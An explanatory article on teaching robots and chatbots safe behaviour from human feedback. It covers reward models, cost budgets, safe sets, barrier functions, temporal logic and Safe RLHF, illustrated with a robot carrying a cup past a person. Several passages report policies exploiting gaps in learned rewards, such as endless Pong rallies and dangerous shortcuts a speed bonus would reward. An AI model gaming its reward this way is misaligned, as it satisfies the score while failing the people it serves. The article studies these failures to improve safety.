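# Learning safe behaviour from human feedback in long-horizon control and robotics

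## What does it mean to teach a robot safe behaviour through human feedback?

In learning from human feedback, people program robots and other controllers by supplying examples and judgements instead of writing rules. A person may guide a robot arm through a task, compare two recordings of its behaviour, mark a recording as safe or unsafe, or take over the controls when something goes wrong. A learning algorithm turns this feedback into a policy, the rule that determines the robot's next action from its current observations. This is hardest in long-horizon tasks, where the robot makes hundreds or thousands of decisions and each one changes the situation it faces next.

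Engineers use human feedback because people can recognise many kinds of good behaviour that they cannot specify. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. To program the goal by hand, an engineer would have to define "a clean table" as a function of the robot's sensor readings. A robot trained on a rough version of that function tends to score well without doing what people wanted.

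### A cup, a table and a seated person

Suppose a kitchen robot carries a full cup past a seated person to a table. If its controller issues 50 commands a second and the trip lasts 20 seconds, the robot makes 1,000 decisions. These numbers are ordinary for current robots. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, ran most of their robots at 50 steps a second. Their sample prompt for peeling vegetables specifies an episode of about 8,000 steps, or 2 minutes and 40 seconds at that rate.

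The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as the position and speed of the robot's joints, the tilt of the cup, the motion of the liquid, and where the person sits. The robot never has direct access to all of this. It receives *observations*, such as camera images and joint readings, which are incomplete. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, an image can show an object's shape while its mass and friction remain uncertain. An *action* is one command to the motors.

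A *rollout* is one run of the policy, in the real world or in simulation. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions from one rollout, and a *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory. For example, a two-second clip of the cup's movement is a segment of 100 steps. The *horizon*, H, is the number of decision steps in the task, which is 1,000 here.

Researchers usually model this problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the liquid is still sloshing from a jerk two seconds ago, the present state has to include the sloshing, because earlier events can affect the next state only through the present one.

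Reward measures progress on the task. Cost is a separate number for unsafe behaviour. Over a whole trajectory τ the two add up independently:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t,a_t), \qquad C(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(s_t,a_t)$$

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when it sets the cup on the table and nothing before that, and incurs a cost of 1 on every step that the cup spends above the person's lap. The straight path crosses the lap for one second, or 50 steps. A path around the back of the chair never crosses it. If the cup reaches the table by the last step either way, both trajectories have a total reward of 1, but the straight one has a cost of 50 and the detour a cost of 0. (Putting a budget on the total cost gives a *constrained* Markov decision process.)

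### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The simplest way to get a policy is to copy someone. In behaviour cloning, a person steers the robot through the task several times, and the algorithm fits a policy π that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here o is the observation and a is the action the person took. This is ordinary supervised learning, as used to train image classifiers, and each demonstration of the cup task adds 1,000 observation-action pairs. The robot does not have to spill anything to learn. But somebody must be able to perform the task, and Christiano and colleagues note that this rules out robots with many joints and a very non-human shape. A clone also copies the demonstrators' habits, so if they were in a hurry and swung the cup over the lap, the robot will too. And the recordings contain only situations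 the demonstrators encountered, which becomes a problem once the robot's own small mistakes lead it into other situations.

In reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task, a reward function scores each step, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high total scores more likely in later attempts. This can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated, but it requires a great many attempts and a reward function, which is hard to write. Gao and colleagues note that attempts on a physical robot use up time, equipment, energy and human supervision, and that a failure may damage an object or leave the robot stuck in a situation where its original plan no longer applies.

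A person could in principle watch and score every attempt the robot makes, but Christiano and colleagues judged that this would take too much human time for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning gets around the expense by training a model to predict the person's judgements, and then letting that model do the scoring. The procedure has two stages, reward model first and policy second, which in practice run in a loop:

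1. The current policy produces some rollouts.
2. The software cuts segments out of them and shows a person two at a time. The person says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared.
3. Supervised learning fits a reward model, which gives a number to each step, so that the totals agree with the person's choices.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more of this predicted reward. The new policy behaves differently, which supplies new segments for step 2.

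The link between numbers and choices in step 3 is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $\hat{R}(A)$ for the predicted reward of segment A, summed over its steps. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{\hat{R}(A)}}{e^{\hat{R}(A)}+e^{\hat{R}(B)}}$$

Suppose clip A shows the robot carrying the cup level, clip B shows it lurching, and the reward model gives them totals of 3 and 1. The formula then gives a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88, that the person chooses A. If the person chooses A, the penalty on the model is −log 0.88, about 0.13. If the person chooses B, the penalty is −log 0.12, about 2.1, and the fitting procedure shifts the two totals much further to reduce it. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88. Chess ratings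 work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who wins.

People misclick and lose concentration, even when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random. This lowers a predicted probability of 0.88 to 0.84 and prevents the model from predicting any choice with more than 95% confidence.

The same team also found that people gave consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent scores, such as marks out of ten. In their simulated robot tasks, a reward model that predicted comparisons worked much better than one that predicted scores. The review *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes work that combines demonstrations with comparisons by assuming that a human's trajectory is always better than the machine's.

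### The 2017 experiments

The deep-learning version of this method began with simulated robots and video games, and chatbot developers adopted it later. Earlier researchers had trained policies from comparisons, but on small problems, and some had asked people to judge whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips of one to two seconds, and used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. They tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games.

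"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" relied on contractors for most of its comparisons. They got a task description of one or two sentences and took three to five seconds to judge an average pair of clips. With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as they did under ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward function. On Atari, with 5,500 comparisons, the method learned substantially on most of the games but matched the standard approach on only some. It never got past the first level of Qbert, and the researchers suspected that short clips of that game are confusing to watch. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

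Some caution about the robot results is warranted because each human-feedback curve comes from a single training run, and an author did the judging on two of the eight tasks. The saving in human effort is harder to dispute, since people gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's or player's interactions with its environment.

Using this method for safety requires people to keep judging the behaviour as it changes during training. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what was missing. In Pong, for instance, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The team also removed the penalty on large motor forces from the standard robot tasks, because a person watching a video cannot see force. For the same reason, a robot that grips a cup too hard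 or leans on someone's arm may look fine in a clip.

The experiments also did not measure harm. The team graded the benchmark tasks by their ordinary reward, and a simulated robot can fall over repeatedly during training without causing damage.

### Vision-language-action models

In 2026 the policy inside a general-purpose robot is often a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Its developers start with a model that can already relate pictures to text, then train it further on recorded robot trajectories. π0.7, a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, outputs 50 steps of motion at a time. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new batch, so on the cup task it would commit to 0.3 to 0.5 seconds of movement at a time, roughly 40 to 67 times in a row.

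π0.7 is trained mostly by imitation, but its training also uses human judgement. Annotators scored recorded episodes from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the parts that contained mistakes. These labels let the model learn from poor attempts without copying them, because the prompt at run time specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a brisk pace. In April 2026 Ai and colleagues reported that π0.7 could make espresso, fold laundry and replace a bin bag without extra training for each task. A month earlier, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes, or more than 30,000 steps at 50 steps a second.

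Factories have started trials. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's newest VLA in November 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the VLA and a companion model that tracks the workflow controlled a humanoid robot that picked metal brackets out of bins on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, with a 96% success rate. DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts.

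Some teams do not use a vision-language-action (VLA) model. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the general-purpose model GPT Astra controlled a humanoid by calling ready-made skills, such as picking, placing and opening drawers. The humanoid tidied a kitchen it had not seen before.

### Why safety needs its own signal

The 96% success rate measures how well the robot handled brackets and bins, and it would be the same whether the robot had brushed past a worker on every trip or on none. The announcement also included a safety result, but 凤凰网 notes that it belongs to a different model, Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted 99.5% of attempts to talk it into dangerous acts with disguised requests. That result has little to do with how an arm moves near a person. The mistake flags in π0.7's training data have a similar limit. Ai and colleagues give the examples of a failed grasp and the wrong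 subtask, which are both failures to complete the task.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, that a robot can nominally succeed at a task and still behave unsafely. They count task success or general robustness as evidence of safety only when a study links it to a reduction in hazards. This seems right. In the cup example, a reward for delivery alone scores the path over the lap and the path around the chair equally. If the reward also includes a bonus for speed, the path over the lap scores higher because it is shorter, and better training on that reward would make the robot take the dangerous path more reliably.

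Human comparisons can only partly fix this by themselves, even though any sensible person would prefer the detour. The cup is over the lap for one second out of twenty, so a two-second clip cut at random from that trajectory has only about a one in six chance of showing any of it. A person who does see it has to weigh progress and danger in a single choice. If both clips show hot coffee above someone's legs, the person still picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every step doesn't change its predictions for clips of equal length. Comparisons can therefore rank every trajectory correctly without establishing where in the ranking the acceptable ones begin. Setting that threshold requires a different kind of information from people, such as an "unsafe" label or a cost with a limit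 on it.

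## What counts as a safe trajectory?

Researchers define a safe trajectory in several ways, and the same run can be safe under one definition but not another. Three runs of the cup-carrying robot illustrate this, each lasting 1,000 steps (20 seconds) and ending with a full cup on the table.

- In the brush, the robot's elbow drifts towards the person at 0.25 metres a second, touches their shoulder for a tenth of a second and moves away. It spends 45 steps within 10 cm of them.
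- In the slow near-misses, the arm creeps to within 4 cm of the person four times but never touches them. Each approach keeps it within 10 cm for 75 steps, which makes 300 in total.
- In the fast pass, the arm swings towards the person's shoulder at 0.8 metres a second and starts to brake 25 cm away, which is too late. The person happens to lean back at that moment, and the arm stops 13 cm short.

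| Definition | Rule for the cup task | Brush | Slow near-misses | Fast pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost budget | On average, at most 50 steps per run within 10 cm of the person | Within budget (45) | Over budget (300) | Within budget (0) |
| No violation | Never a touch or a spill | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bounded probability | A touch or spill in at most 1 run in 100 | Counts as a violation | Does not count | Does not count |
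| Safe set | The robot can always still avoid a touch or a spill | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Timing rule | Never a touch, and never more than one second at a time within 10 cm | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The cost budget and the bounded probability apply to a policy over many runs, so the table gives what a single run contributes to each.

### A budget for the average run

The cost budget turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget B:

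$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] \le B$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over all the runs the policy could produce. In the cup task, each step within 10 cm of the person adds 1 to the cost, and B is 50. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations, partly because the constraint has the same mathematical form as the reward.

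A budget makes sense for harms that add up, such as wear on a gripper or the discomfort of having an arm hover nearby. It works poorly for injuries, because many good runs can offset a terrible one. Suppose the robot keeps its distance on 19 trips out of 20, and on the twentieth it leans on the person for all 1,000 steps. The average cost per trip is 1,000/20 = 50, so the policy meets the budget. A policy that never touches anyone but spends 51 steps of every trip 9 cm from the person exceeds the budget.

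Skewed costs like these are common. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that one violation often leads to others. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a hazardous situation soon afterwards. A few runs therefore have much higher costs than the typical run and can dominate the average.

Many versions also discount future costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. The discount becomes large over a long horizon. With γ = 0.99, a touch at step 1,000 counts about 0.00004 times as much as one at the start, although it does the same harm.

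*Saute RL* (2022) uses a stricter version, in which every run has to stay within the budget with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to requiring that each step cost no more than what remains of the budget. This rules out the trip on which the robot leans on the person throughout. It still allows a brush on every trip, because the brush costs 45, which is within the budget, and the cost function assigns the same number to a touch as to a 9 cm gap. An engineer could assign a higher cost to a touch, but would then have to decide how many near-misses should equal one touch.

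### No violations, or very few

The next definition allows no violations at all. Let F be the *failure set*, the states that count as harm in themselves, which here means any contact with the person and any spill. The policy has to satisfy

$$P(s_t \notin F \ \text{for every } t) = 1$$

The run with the brush fails this test, and the other two pass. Hardly any policy could pass it in a real kitchen, because the person may stand up into the arm. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually lower the reward, and a robot that had to rule out every conceivable contact might never start moving.

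A more practical version accepts a small probability δ that anything goes wrong during the run:

$$P(s_t \in F \ \text{for some } t) \le \delta$$

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) states the same condition in terms of staying safe. The robot must remain in the permitted states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, up to one run in 100 may include a touch or a spill.

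The probability should cover the whole trip because small risks at each step accumulate. If every step independently carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of contact, the chance of at least one contact in 1,000 steps would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

This definition is not equivalent to a cost budget, as Mestres and colleagues point out, but a budget can guarantee it. The probability of any violation is never greater than the expected number of steps in violation:

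$$P(s_t \in F \ \text{for some } t) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}[\text{number of steps in } F]$$

A budget of 0.01 expected steps of contact or spilling therefore keeps the robot within the 1% limit, but it is stricter than necessary. A brush lasts five steps, so brushing the person on one trip in 100 gives an expected 0.05 steps of contact, five times the budget. To stay within the budget, the robot could brush the person on at most one trip in 500.

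The probability also leaves out severity, since a tap on the shoulder and a scald each count as one violation.

### The point of no return

The fast pass satisfies every definition so far because they all depend only on what happened. During part of the pass, however, the robot could no longer have avoided the person by its own actions.

A full cup limits how hard the robot can brake. Suppose coffee spills at any deceleration above 1 metre per second squared, and the arm has no room to swerve. The robot then needs v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, which is 32 cm at 0.8 metres per second. If it is moving at that speed 25 cm from the person, it has not touched anyone yet, but it can no longer avoid both touching the person and spilling the coffee unless the person moves.

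Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, illustrate the same distinction with a car in a forest. The failure set contains the states in which the car has hit a tree. A larger set contains the positions and speeds from which the driver will hit one whatever they do. Control theorists call this larger set the *backward reachable tube* of the failure set. The *safe set* is everything outside it:

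$$S_{\text{safe}}=\{\,s_0 : \text{some policy keeps } s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t \ge 0,\ \text{whatever the disturbance}\,\}$$

A disturbance is anything the robot does not control, such as friction or the person's movements. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the same worst-case definition over a limited period.

For the cup robot, a state with distance d and speed v is in the safe set when d is greater than v²/2. At 20 cm from the person, the robot is inside the safe set at 0.2 metres a second and outside it at 0.8. The boundary depends on how the robot can move. If the cup were half empty, the robot could brake harder and the safe set would be larger, but the same states would count as contact.

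Under this definition, a trajectory is safe if it never leaves the safe set. The slow near-misses are safe because a robot moving at 0.1 metres a second can stop within 5 mm. The fast pass is unsafe because the robot could not have stopped in time if the person had stayed still.

The calculation assumes that the person does not lean forward. If the worst case included the person lunging at a stationary robot, almost no state near them would be safe. Someone therefore has to decide which human movements the robot must allow for.

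### Computing or certifying the safe set

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the safe set from a margin ℓ(s), which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failures. For the cup robot, take ℓ to be the gap between arm and shoulder, with braking limited so that nothing spills. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, use a discounted form of this value function:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

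V measures only the worst moment of the best available plan, whereas a total reward adds up all the steps. If V is negative, every policy eventually fails. When there are disturbances, the formula also takes the minimum over all possible disturbances.

At 40 cm and 0.8 metres a second, the best the robot can do is stop 8 cm short, so V is 8 cm. At 25 cm, V is −7 cm. The algorithm finds these values by working backwards from the failure set. The value of a state is either its present margin or the best value reachable in the next step, whichever is smaller:

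$$V(s)=\min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\}$$

This finds the largest possible safe set, but *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that it takes a lot of computation when the state has many dimensions. The state of an arm with seven joints has 14 dimensions, a position and a speed for each joint, so a grid with 50 points per dimension would have about 6 × 10²³ points.

A *control barrier function* avoids that search. An engineer proposes a set of states and a function h that is zero or positive inside it, then proves that from every state in the set some action keeps h from falling too fast. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the condition for a robot that acts in discrete steps, with ρ between 0 and 1:

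$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge \rho\, h(s_t)$$

If the robot starts inside the set and always takes such an action, h at step t is at least ρᵗ times its starting value, so h never becomes negative and the robot stays in the set. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety as never leaving a chosen set.

For the cup robot, h = d − v²/2 works as long as d and v are accurate. This is the distance that would be left between the robot and the person after the robot stopped. Full braking keeps h constant, because the required stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the gap. With ρ = 0.98, h can shrink by at most 2% per step, so it takes at least 34 steps, or about 0.7 seconds, to halve, and the robot slows down as it gets closer. Distance alone would be a poor choice of h, because when the robot is 1 cm from the person and approaching at 0.8 metres a second, no gentle action keeps the distance positive.

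The set that an engineer certifies in this way may be much smaller than the true safe set, and the robot then keeps further from unsafe states than it needs to. Kim and colleagues add that any such proof holds only within its model of the robot and its surroundings. Even when a state is in the safe set, which means that a safe action exists there, a learned policy may still choose an unsafe action unless a safety filter replaces it.

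### Rules about order and timing

The robot stays inside the safe set during the slow near-misses, but few people would like an arm hovering 4 cm from their shoulder four times in 20 seconds. People would object partly to how long the arm stays there, so the rule has to include time.

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such rules. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, explain how it works. The basic statements compare a measurement with a threshold, such as "the distance is at least 10 cm". Writers combine them with "and", "not" and "if", and with three operators for time:

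- G[a,b] means "at all times between a and b seconds from now".
- F[a,b] means "at some time between a and b seconds from now".
- U[a,b] means "until", so that one condition holds until another becomes true within that window.

Without a window, G covers the whole run. The timing rule for the cup is then

$$G(d \ge 1\text{ cm}) \ \wedge\ G\big(d < 10\text{ cm} \Rightarrow F_{[0,1]}\, d \ge 10\text{ cm}\big)$$

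In words, the robot must always stay at least 1 cm away, and whenever it comes within 10 cm, it must be back outside 10 cm within one second. The brush violates the first requirement, and each slow near-miss violates the second because it lasts a second and a half.

STL also provides a score, called *robustness*, for the margin by which a run meets or breaks a rule. For an "always" rule, the score is the smallest margin at any point in the run. On the rule to stay at least 1 cm away, the brush scores −1 cm, the slow near-misses score 3 cm and the fast pass scores 12 cm. The fast pass gets the best score even though it depended on luck. A further rule limiting the speed to 0.25 metres a second within 30 cm of the person would catch it, but somebody has to think of writing that rule.

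Temporal logic can also express the order of events. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) defines ten reusable rules for kitchen and tabletop robots. One requires a stable grasp until the robot releases the object. Another forbids a gripper that has touched raw food from touching clean items until the gripper is sanitised. A single snapshot is not enough to check the second rule, because a gripper holding a clean bowl looks the same whether or not it handled raw chicken a minute earlier. To turn that rule into a set of forbidden states, an engineer would have to add a record of past contamination to the state.

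Some rules also take time to check. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) measures this delay as the number of future steps needed to decide whether a formula holds. For the one-second rule, the delay is up to 50 steps after the arm first comes too close.

### Unsafe successes and safe failures

All three runs would pass a test of task success, which checks only whether the cup ends up on the table. Huang and colleagues monitored seven general-purpose robot policies in simulated kitchens and on simulated tabletops and found violations even in successful rollouts. Policies with higher success rates were not necessarily safer.

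A robot can also fail its task without harming anyone. Suppose the person gets up, and the robot sets the cup on the nearest counter and waits. Kim and colleagues count this as failing safely if the robot detects the risk early and leaves things in a state from which it can recover. A robot that starts somewhere safe and never moves would also be safe under most of these definitions, so researchers pair a safety constraint with a reward for doing the task.

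### What the formulas leave out

Kim and colleagues divide safety in long manipulation tasks into four categories. The first, *physical safety*, concerns harm to people, objects, the robot or its surroundings. The cup example has so far covered only part of this category. Distance is an incomplete measure of physical safety, since a robot can also damage a cup by squeezing it. One evaluation in their survey counts a run as a failure if the contact force exceeds 30 newtons for three steps in a row.

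*Procedural safety* concerns the order of a task's steps, the task's preconditions, and whether the robot can still recover from a mistake. For example, the robot should check that the table is clear before putting the cup down. Temporal logic handles such requirements well once someone has listed them.

*Operational safety* concerns situations in which the robot should not continue on its own. Suppose steam from the coffee fogs the camera, so the robot can no longer locate the person. The formulas above refer to the true state, which the robot never observes directly, so it may be well inside the safe set without having good evidence that it is.

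*Semantic safety* concerns dangerous instructions and misunderstood goals. If the seated person is a toddler, or the cup contains drain cleaner, a smooth delivery that satisfies all five rules in the table is still dangerous. The mistake is that the failure set omits these cases, and no calculation based on that set would reveal the omission.

### Who chooses the definition

Wachi and colleagues say that the choice of definition depends on how safe the application needs to be, and on whether the policy has to be safe during training or only afterwards. For example, some collisions that are acceptable when a robot practises in simulation would be unacceptable if it were practising beside a person.

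Engineers can also combine definitions. For the cup, a sensible combination would be the safe set for contact and spills, a timing rule for hovering, and a budget for mild discomfort. An average budget alone seems hard to defend where a single violation could injure someone.

Standards bodies and regulators make some of these decisions. Kim and colleagues cite ISO 10218 and ANSI/RIA R15.06, two safety standards for industrial robots. Huang and colleagues draw on a technical manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and on the US Food and Drug Administration's Food Code.

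Developers usually decide the rest. In Yang and colleagues' method, the user supplies the barrier function. Tayal and Nambi have a vision-language model score camera images for danger, but they chose the questions and set the weights by hand. Their default weights for navigation are 5 for closeness to an obstacle and 2 for how much the obstacle is hidden from view.

Tumova and colleagues describe other ways to obtain a specification, including translating it from ordinary language and learning it from examples of good and bad behaviour. Learning is attractive because, as Li and colleagues argue, many real limits are subjective and hard to write down. In the cup example, nobody in the kitchen chose the thresholds of 10 cm and one second, and the person in the chair might well choose different ones.

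## How does this differ from fine-tuning a language model on single responses?

When developers fine-tune a chatbot on human feedback, they usually treat each exchange as over after one reply. The model receives a prompt and writes a response, someone judges the response, and the response doesn't affect the next prompt. This setup is called a *contextual bandit*. The prompt is the context, each possible response is an action, and the judgement is the reward. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a sequential problem with a horizon of 1.

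For a prompt x and a response y, the bandit objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

The sequential objective for a robot is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

In single-response fine-tuning, which is a bandit problem, prompts come from a fixed pool D, so a bad answer to one prompt does not make the next one harder. In the sequential problem, each action helps determine the next state, so the policy partly creates the situations it has to deal with.

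### Safe RLHF, step by step

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a separate safety signal to the training of chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The paper used Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot now several generations old, but the method is still the usual reference point for work on safety feedback.

Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. They then compared responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Separating the two questions also raised agreement between workers to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, from 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

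The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model R with the Bradley-Terry formula. The harmlessness comparisons train a cost model C in the same way, but its loss has two extra terms for the safety labels:

$$L_C=-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

Here y_w is the more harmful response, y_l is the less harmful one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The label s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term ranks the two responses. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, which sets a threshold that comparisons alone cannot establish. A cost of 2, for instance, corresponds to a probability of 0.88 that the response is harmful.

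The last stage trains the policy. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that for every possible response. They settled for a limit on the average:

$$\max_{\theta}\ J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le 0$$

$$J_R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)],\qquad J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d$$

θ stands for the policy's parameters, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. The team used d = 0 in the first round of training and d = 3 in the next two. A Lagrange multiplier λ then turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one:

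$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The multiplier acts as a price on harm, and the algorithm adjusts it as training goes on:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k)$$

In the third round, the multiplier λ started at 1 and the learning rate α was 0.04. If the average cost had been −0.5, J_C would have been 2.5, and one update would have raised λ to about 1.11. When the average cost falls below the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Extreme weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

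After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's responses to test prompts to be harmful, down from 53.08% for the original Alpaca. Many of those prompts were deliberate attempts to provoke harmful responses. Human judges also found the final model more helpful.

Safe RLHF constrains the average harm across responses, so many harmless responses can offset a harmful one, as with a robot's cost budget. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint, and replaces the average with a high-confidence test. Dai and colleagues list Safe RLHF's restriction to single-turn conversations as a limitation.

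### Judging one action at a time

In a bandit, the interaction ends after one response, so a person can judge that response on its own. Whether a robot's action is good or bad often depends on its later actions. For example, a fast approach towards the seated person is safe only if the cup robot then brakes early enough.

Lang and colleagues compare whole conversations rather than single responses. A chatbot that asks a clarifying question may look worse than one that answers immediately, and a rater can tell which was better only by seeing how the conversation continues. Similarly, a team that applied the single-response method to each robot action would reward actions that look fine on their own but lead to unsafe situations.

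### Finding the step that caused the harm

Safe RLHF gives a reward and a cost only at the last token of a response (a token is a word or part of a word). The training algorithm must then work out which earlier tokens deserve credit or blame, a problem known as *credit assignment*. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, reports that even giving every token the same credit works reasonably well for single responses. This method becomes less informative over long interactions, where a wrong decision at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct ones after it.

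A single label on the whole cup trip doesn't identify which steps were unsafe. If the robot's elbow brushes the person for five of 1,000 steps and someone marks the trip unsafe, blaming every step equally penalises the other 995 just as much. The cause may be a slight drift that began a second before the contact. A policy trained on too few such labels could learn to avoid something irrelevant, such as the way it set down the cup.

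The cleanest way to find the cause is to go back to the state before a suspect step, try another action, and compare the outcomes. Zhang proves that this gives an unbiased estimate of the action's effect if both attempts start from the same state and continue under the same rules. With text, a developer can approximate this by feeding the first half of a response back into the model and sampling a new ending. With a real robot, someone would also have to restore the person's posture and the motion of the coffee.

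Even unlimited recordings may not show whether a robot's action helped or hurt. Suppose a robot slows down exactly when a person is about to stand, the recordings do not show that cue, and there is never any contact. Slowing down may have prevented a collision every time. Or full speed may have been safe, and slowing at other moments would have caused a collision. Zhang gives a formal version of this case, in which no method can tell from the recorded history, action and outcome which explanation is right.

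Length affects the comparisons too. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) consider users who want different things but all dislike unsafe steps. They prove that every user will prefer any safe trajectory to any unsafe one if the penalty for an unsafe step is more than 2L times the largest reward or penalty a user attaches to a single step apart from safety, where L is the number of steps. The guarantee therefore requires a penalty more than 2 times as large for one step and more than 2,000 times as large for 1,000 steps, because many small advantages over a long run could outweigh one unsafe step.

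### Withholding a response and undoing an action

Text can do permanent harm once somebody reads it, but a developer can check a chatbot's full response before anyone sees it, discard it and generate another. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) goes further and adjusts the balance of reward and cost during generation, without changing the underlying model.

A robot's trajectory does not exist until the robot has carried it out. A safety filter can inspect the next command, or the next half-second of them, but it has to predict their effects. If the prediction is wrong and the robot spills coffee on someone, it cannot try again from the same starting point.

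### Small differences in continuous actions

A language model chooses each token from a fixed list. A robot's commands are usually continuous quantities such as speeds and forces, so there are infinitely many possible actions and no way to score each one. Very similar actions can also have different consequences.

Suppose the cup robot is 34 cm from the person and moving towards them at 0.8 metres per second. Braking at 1 metre per second squared stops it 2 cm short. Braking at 0.9 takes almost 36 cm, so the arm touches the person, and braking at 1.1 spills the coffee. Only decelerations between about 0.94 and 1 avoid both. A reward or cost model trained on human judgements would need to be accurate within that range, but a person watching a video could hardly tell these decelerations apart.

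Small changes can matter in text as well as in robotics, since a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In practice, though, a developer can read the sentence before releasing it, while a robot has a few hundredths of a second to choose how hard to brake.

### Exploration and refusal

Reinforcement learning needs attempts that might go badly. In Safe RLHF, those attempts were pieces of text. From the second round on, researchers wrote prompts to provoke harmful responses and used the results to train the next model. The people most exposed were the crowdworkers who read the responses, and Dai and colleagues offered them regular meetings to reduce stress. The equivalent on a robot would be to provoke collisions and learn from them, which is acceptable in simulation or with a crash-test dummy but not with a person. Training data for real robots therefore tends to contain few examples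 of the worst outcomes.

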